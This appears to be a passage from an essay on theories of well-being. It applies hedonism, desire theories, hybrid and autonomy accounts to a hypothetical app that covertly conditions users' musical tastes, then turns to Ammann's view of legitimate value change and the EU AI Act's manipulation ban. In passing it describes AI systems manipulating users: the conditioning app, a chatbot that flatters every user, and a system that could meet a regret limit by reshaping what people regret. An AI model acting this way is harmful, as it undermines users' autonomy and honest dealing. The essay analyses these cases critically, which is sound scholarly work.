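Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, distinguished three kinds of theory about what is best for someone: what makes them happiest, what best fulfills their desires, or a set of things that are good for them whether or not they want them.

Hedonism, the view that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain, belongs to the first kind. In Jeremy Bentham's version, only the intensity and duration of a pleasure affect its value, so Tara, Colin and Wes have gained equally from their evenings. A hedonist can still object to the app because Colin would be upset to find out, or because Wes lost sleep watching the clips, but not because their pleasure is the wrong kind.

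The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give people whatever experiences they valued most, such as writing a great novel, without their knowing they were plugged in. Many people would refuse, which suggests that they care about more than how life feels. The objection doesn't apply to Colin, who hears real quartets. It applies better to someone who enjoys feeling loved by a companion chatbot that only simulates love. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives hedonists a reply. People refuse the machine because they believe some activities are valuable in themselves, and hedonism can explain why that belief is useful, since people get more pleasure from activities they see this way.

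Desire theories avoid the experience machine objection, since someone who wants to write a novel doesn't get what they want by hallucinating that they wrote one. These theories have more trouble with a system that can create desires, because it can create ones that are easy to satisfy. Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong desire to take it every morning, and severe suffering if that desire goes unmet. If well-being is the sum of satisfied desires, becoming addicted would improve a person's life. An app that made people want it more without liking it more would be a milder case.

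One repair gives priority to desires about one's life as a whole. On this view, someone who would rather not be an addict gains nothing from the drug. This repair applies to Wes only if he has some ambition that the clips frustrate, and a system may be able to change that ambition too.

Another repair relies on what people would want if they knew all the relevant facts except facts about what is good. But Wes might learn everything about the clips and his conditioning and still want to watch. John Rawls imagines a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that counting grass is the best life for her. Heathwood, who defends theories based on people's actual desires, lists many writers who regard defective desires as a decisive objection to those theories.

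The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the difficulty to Aristotle's idea that people desire things because they think them good, rather than the reverse. Tara fits this description because she came to want the quartets by discovering what was in them, whereas the app gave Colin the desire without that discovery.

### Enjoying what is good

*Well-being as enjoying the good* (Kagan, 2009) explores a theory on which a person is well off to the extent that they enjoy objectively good things. *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good* (Hurka, 2019) explains that neither the enjoyment nor the goodness of its object is enough alone. Someone who understands the quartets but takes no pleasure in them gains no well-being, although Kagan allows that understanding may make their life better in another sense. Pleasure in something worthless adds a little well-being at best, which is why Wes does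 badly.

Colin's case depends on whether he enjoys the music itself. As Hurka points out, someone who reads poetry while enjoying chocolate isn't enjoying the poetry. The pleasure has to be pleasure in the good thing. Kagan adds, plausibly, that the good thing should also cause the pleasure. Perhaps the quartets just make Colin feel that good news is coming, as the smell of chlorine might cheer someone who spent happy summers at a pool. Then he resembles the chocolate eater and gains little more than Wes does. Or perhaps the conditioning only stopped him from wincing, and once he could sit through the music he began to hear how the themes fit together. If that is what he enjoys now, his pleasure counts as fully as Tara's.

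Playing both listeners a version with the same instruments and notes, but in scrambled order, could help tell these apart. Tara's rating should drop sharply. If Colin still gives it an 8, his pleasure doesn't depend on what is good in the quartets. A music service could run this test on its own users, though someone would first have to decide which qualities make the music good.

It also matters how much more pleasure and understanding are worth together than apart. Suppose an hour of pleasure alone is worth 2 points and an hour of following a quartet with understanding is worth 3. If the values add up, Tara gets 5 points an hour, and Wes can match her hour by watching clips for two and a half hours. If an hour of enjoying the quartet with understanding is worth 10 points, he needs five hours. On what Hurka calls radical theories, pleasure and understanding have no value apart, so no number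 of hours is enough. An optimizer that can readily produce hours of easy pleasure will therefore look much better on some of these theories than on others.

Theories that list several goods can treat the app's effects separately. Hooker describes a list that includes pleasure, friendship, achievement, autonomy and knowledge of important matters. On such a theory, Colin's pleasure counts in full, and any loss of autonomy counts as a separate harm.

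Hurka doubts that enjoying the good combines a subjective element with an objective one. A pleasure in chocolate is as much a pleasure as one in poetry, so being a pleasure can't make the difference. The attitude's fit with its object matters instead. Compassion, for example, fits another person's pain even though compassion hurts. Whether an attitude fits doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of it, and doesn't seem to depend on how the attitude came about. If Colin hears what Tara hears and enjoys it for the same reasons, his pleasure fits the music as well as hers does. A defender of this theory can object to conditioning when it produces the wrong sort of pleasure, but needs a further principle to object to the conditioning itself.

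Critics also find it elitist to rank Tara's evenings above Wes's. The theory doesn't give anyone permission to interfere, since a person can believe that Wes is wasting his time and also that he has a right to. But a company that trained a system to promote enjoyment of the good would have to decide what is good, and few users would want it to.

### Conditions on where an attitude came from

Many people will feel that Colin has lost something even if he hears everything Tara hears. They are probably reacting in part to what the app did. Someone who breaks into a house to leave a gift wrongs the owner, but the owner still has the gift. Similarly, Colin may have a complaint even if his enjoyment is worth just as much to him. To show that it is worth less to him, a theory has to treat the origin of the enjoyment as part of well-being.

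Sumner (1996) identifies well-being with authentic happiness, which is informed and autonomous satisfaction with one's life. These conditions address cases where people report contentment because poverty or oppression has taught them to expect little. Satisfaction is informed if learning the relevant facts wouldn't undo it, and autonomous if the person's standards don't come from something like indoctrination.

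The information requirement works well for induced judgments. In the earlier example, a chatbot assured a man that he was right to leave his brother off a guest list. If his satisfaction would vanish once he learned that the chatbot takes every user's side, it isn't authentic. If he would still be as satisfied after hearing his brother's account, the chatbot's flattery is a weaker reason to discount his satisfaction.

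Suppose the app discloses that it conditioned Wes's taste, and after months of thought, free from further conditioning, he decides to keep it. His satisfaction then meets the requirement to be informed and autonomous, so Sumner's theory can't rank him below an equally satisfied Tara. In *Authentic Happiness*, Bognar (2010) argues that Sumner's conditions lead to an extreme form of subjectivism. One reason to suspect this is that the person's own reaction determines which facts matter, so a fact that would leave Wes unmoved can't count against his happiness.

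Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) examines preferences that adapt to what is available, as when a fox who can't reach the grapes decides they are sour. Elster distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want less, because the fox's preference changes without his noticing or choosing it. This can happen without a manipulator, so the idea also covers a feed that narrows someone's tastes as a side effect. Elster suggests checking whether the preference reverses when the options change. If Wes loses interest in the clips once he has easy access to music, friends and football, he had probably adapted to a poor selection. A preference that comes from learning should be more stable.

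However, conditioning can persist after a person's options change, so a stable taste may still be an engineered one. Unchosen adaptation is not always a loss, either. If someone came to value relationships over fitness after a disabling accident, it would be harsh to discount their later satisfaction just because they didn't plan the change. Kanwal and Tran point to harder cases from feminist and critical race scholarship, in which unequal power shapes what people want from work and care and how readily they obey. In such cases, someone's contentment is poor evidence that they have what they need.

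Harry Frankfurt's 1971 account of free will suggests a test based on a person's present desires. People have desires about their desires, and a desire is more fully their own if they want it to move them to act. For example, a craving is more fully an addict's own if he is glad of it than if he hates it. Colin passes this test if he is glad to be someone who loves Bartók, and Wes could pass it in the same way.

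The manipulation objection is that the app could also produce Colin's gladness. It might play the quartets before messages that praise people with refined taste, until he wants to be one of them. Frankfurt accepted this consequence because he thought it matters whether a person identifies with a desire, not what caused them to. His position is consistent as a view about responsibility for action, but it makes endorsement a weak safeguard against a system that can influence what people endorse.

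John Christman's historical account, published in 1991, adds a condition about how a desire formed. A desire is autonomous if the person didn't resist its development when attending to it, or wouldn't have resisted had they attended to it. Their reflection must also be reasonably rational, unimpaired and free of self-deception. Colin's taste isn't autonomous if he would have deleted the app on discovering the trick, but it may be if he would have laughed and let it continue. The same conditioning can therefore produce an autonomous desire in one person and not in another, which seems right if autonomy depends on each person's own standards.

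Such accounts are about how a person came to enjoy something and leave out what they enjoy. Suppose Wes had signed up for a course in appreciating progress bars, taught openly by an enthusiast, and could have left at any time. His taste would then pass all these tests of origin. Anyone who still thinks he gains less than Tara believes that what a person enjoys matters too.

### When the endorsement is also induced

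Every endorsement test relies on a person's judgment, which the system may also have shaped. Asking whether Colin endorses his endorsement doesn't solve this, because the system may have shaped that second judgment too. Voorhoeve raises a related problem for theories that equate welfare with satisfying the preferences people would have after ideally rational and informed deliberation. People care about which preferences they have, and their views about which ones are good to have can change. Even if Colin deliberated perfectly both when he disliked Bartók and after he came to love him, he might reach different conclusions about which preference leaves him better off.

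The limit that Kanwal and Tran put on the final self's regret has the same problem, because it measures dissatisfaction with the whole course of events $\tau$ by the preferences $\theta_T$ that the person has at the end:

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau; \theta_T) \le \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$ is the most regret the designers will tolerate. A system can meet this limit by making people less inclined to regret things, so the proposal relies heavily on its separate limits on influence and false beliefs.

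The regress stops if the final condition isn't another endorsement. Christman's requirement of unimpaired reflection partly meets this standard, because being able to question a taste is different from approving of it. An outsider can check whether Colin knows what the app did, can state a reason against keeping the taste, and can go a month without the app. A system could weaken those abilities too, but a researcher who finds them weakened has evidence of a problem even if Colin says he is content. Such checks can give a reason to trust or doubt a person's own verdict, though they can't prove that an enjoyment is good for that person.

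Kagan's theory avoids the regress differently, because an enjoyment can count without anyone's approval. But someone has to judge which things are good, and a system might influence that judgment too.

### Education and other welcome changes

A rule that excludes everything like Colin's conditioning might also exclude the values children learn from their parents. Parents reward children for sharing long before the children understand why it matters. Kanwal and Tran trace this practice to Aristotle, who thought that moral education should shape desire through habit. So the objection to conditioning can't be that it rewards a taste before someone understands it. A more plausible difference is that good parents also give reasons, withdraw the rewards as the child comes to understand, and leave the grown child able to reject what they taught.

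John Stuart Mill offers another defense of educated taste. He thought that some pleasures are better in kind than others, and that we can find out which by asking competent judges, people who have experienced both. If Tara still enjoys pop songs but would give them up before the quartets, that is some evidence that the quartets give the better kind of pleasure.

Wes has also experienced both music and clips, and he prefers the clips. Mill's test therefore works only if nobody has tampered with the judges. Otherwise, an app could win any comparison by conditioning them. Mill also thought that people can lose their capacity for higher pleasures if their work and company give them no chance to use it. That would be a reason to give less weight to the preferences of someone who had watched only clips for years, but it could also become an excuse to dismiss anyone who disagrees.

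In her work on aspiration, Agnes Callard explains how someone can reasonably pursue a value they don't yet have. Before her lessons, Tara couldn't fully appreciate the quartets, so her tastes gave her little reason to persist. But she might have suspected that she was missing something and acted on that suspicion. Callard calls such reasons proleptic because they rest on an incomplete grasp of a value that the person hopes to understand better. Tara's later love of Bartók then completes a project of her own. Even if she had rewarded herself with chocolate for sitting through the slow movements, she would have been using a kind of conditioning for her own purpose.

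Colin had no such project, but many good tastes begin without one, as when a friend drags someone to a concert. An advertisement can also make someone suspect they are missing something. Aspiration is good evidence that a change belongs to the person, but requiring it for every new pleasure would be too demanding.

Nora Ammann, an AI alignment researcher, judges whether a value change is legitimate by the process behind it, mainly by how far the person directs that process and can slow, stop or redirect it. In one of Ammann's examples, a man suspects that there is something in jazz and spends weeks listening until he loves it. In another, a person joins a cult that uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make its members love jazz. Both acquire the same taste, so any difference in legitimacy must come from how they acquired it. In a third, a person becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommender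 keeps showing videos about it. Ammann considers this change neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. Nobody was coerced, but the person was passively exposed to the videos, which served a company's interests and may have encouraged compulsive use.

On this account Colin's conditioning looks illegitimate because, although he could delete the app at any time, he can't steer a process he doesn't know about. The account has trouble with people who want to give up control. For example, someone who knows she would otherwise quit treatment might enter a clinic that won't let her leave for a month. The change could be legitimate even though she can't stop it halfway. Ammann presents self-determination as a starting point, not a complete standard.

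*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, which outlines Ammann's argument, adds that AI systems should not prevent legitimate changes in people's values either. A music service that kept Tara on pop songs to preserve her original taste would fail her by blocking such a change, whereas the app failed Colin by conditioning him.

The EU's AI Act regulates how AI systems influence people and the harm this causes, not the worth of what people come to enjoy. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort behavior. The technique must appreciably weaken people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The provider doesn't have to intend the distortion. A separate clause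 covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines exclude lawful persuasion from the ban, such as transparent appeals that respect a person's autonomy. Colin's app influences him without his knowledge, but Article 5 probably permits it, since a love of Bartók does him no significant harm. Wes would have a stronger case if the clips seriously damaged his health, but not merely because they are worthless.
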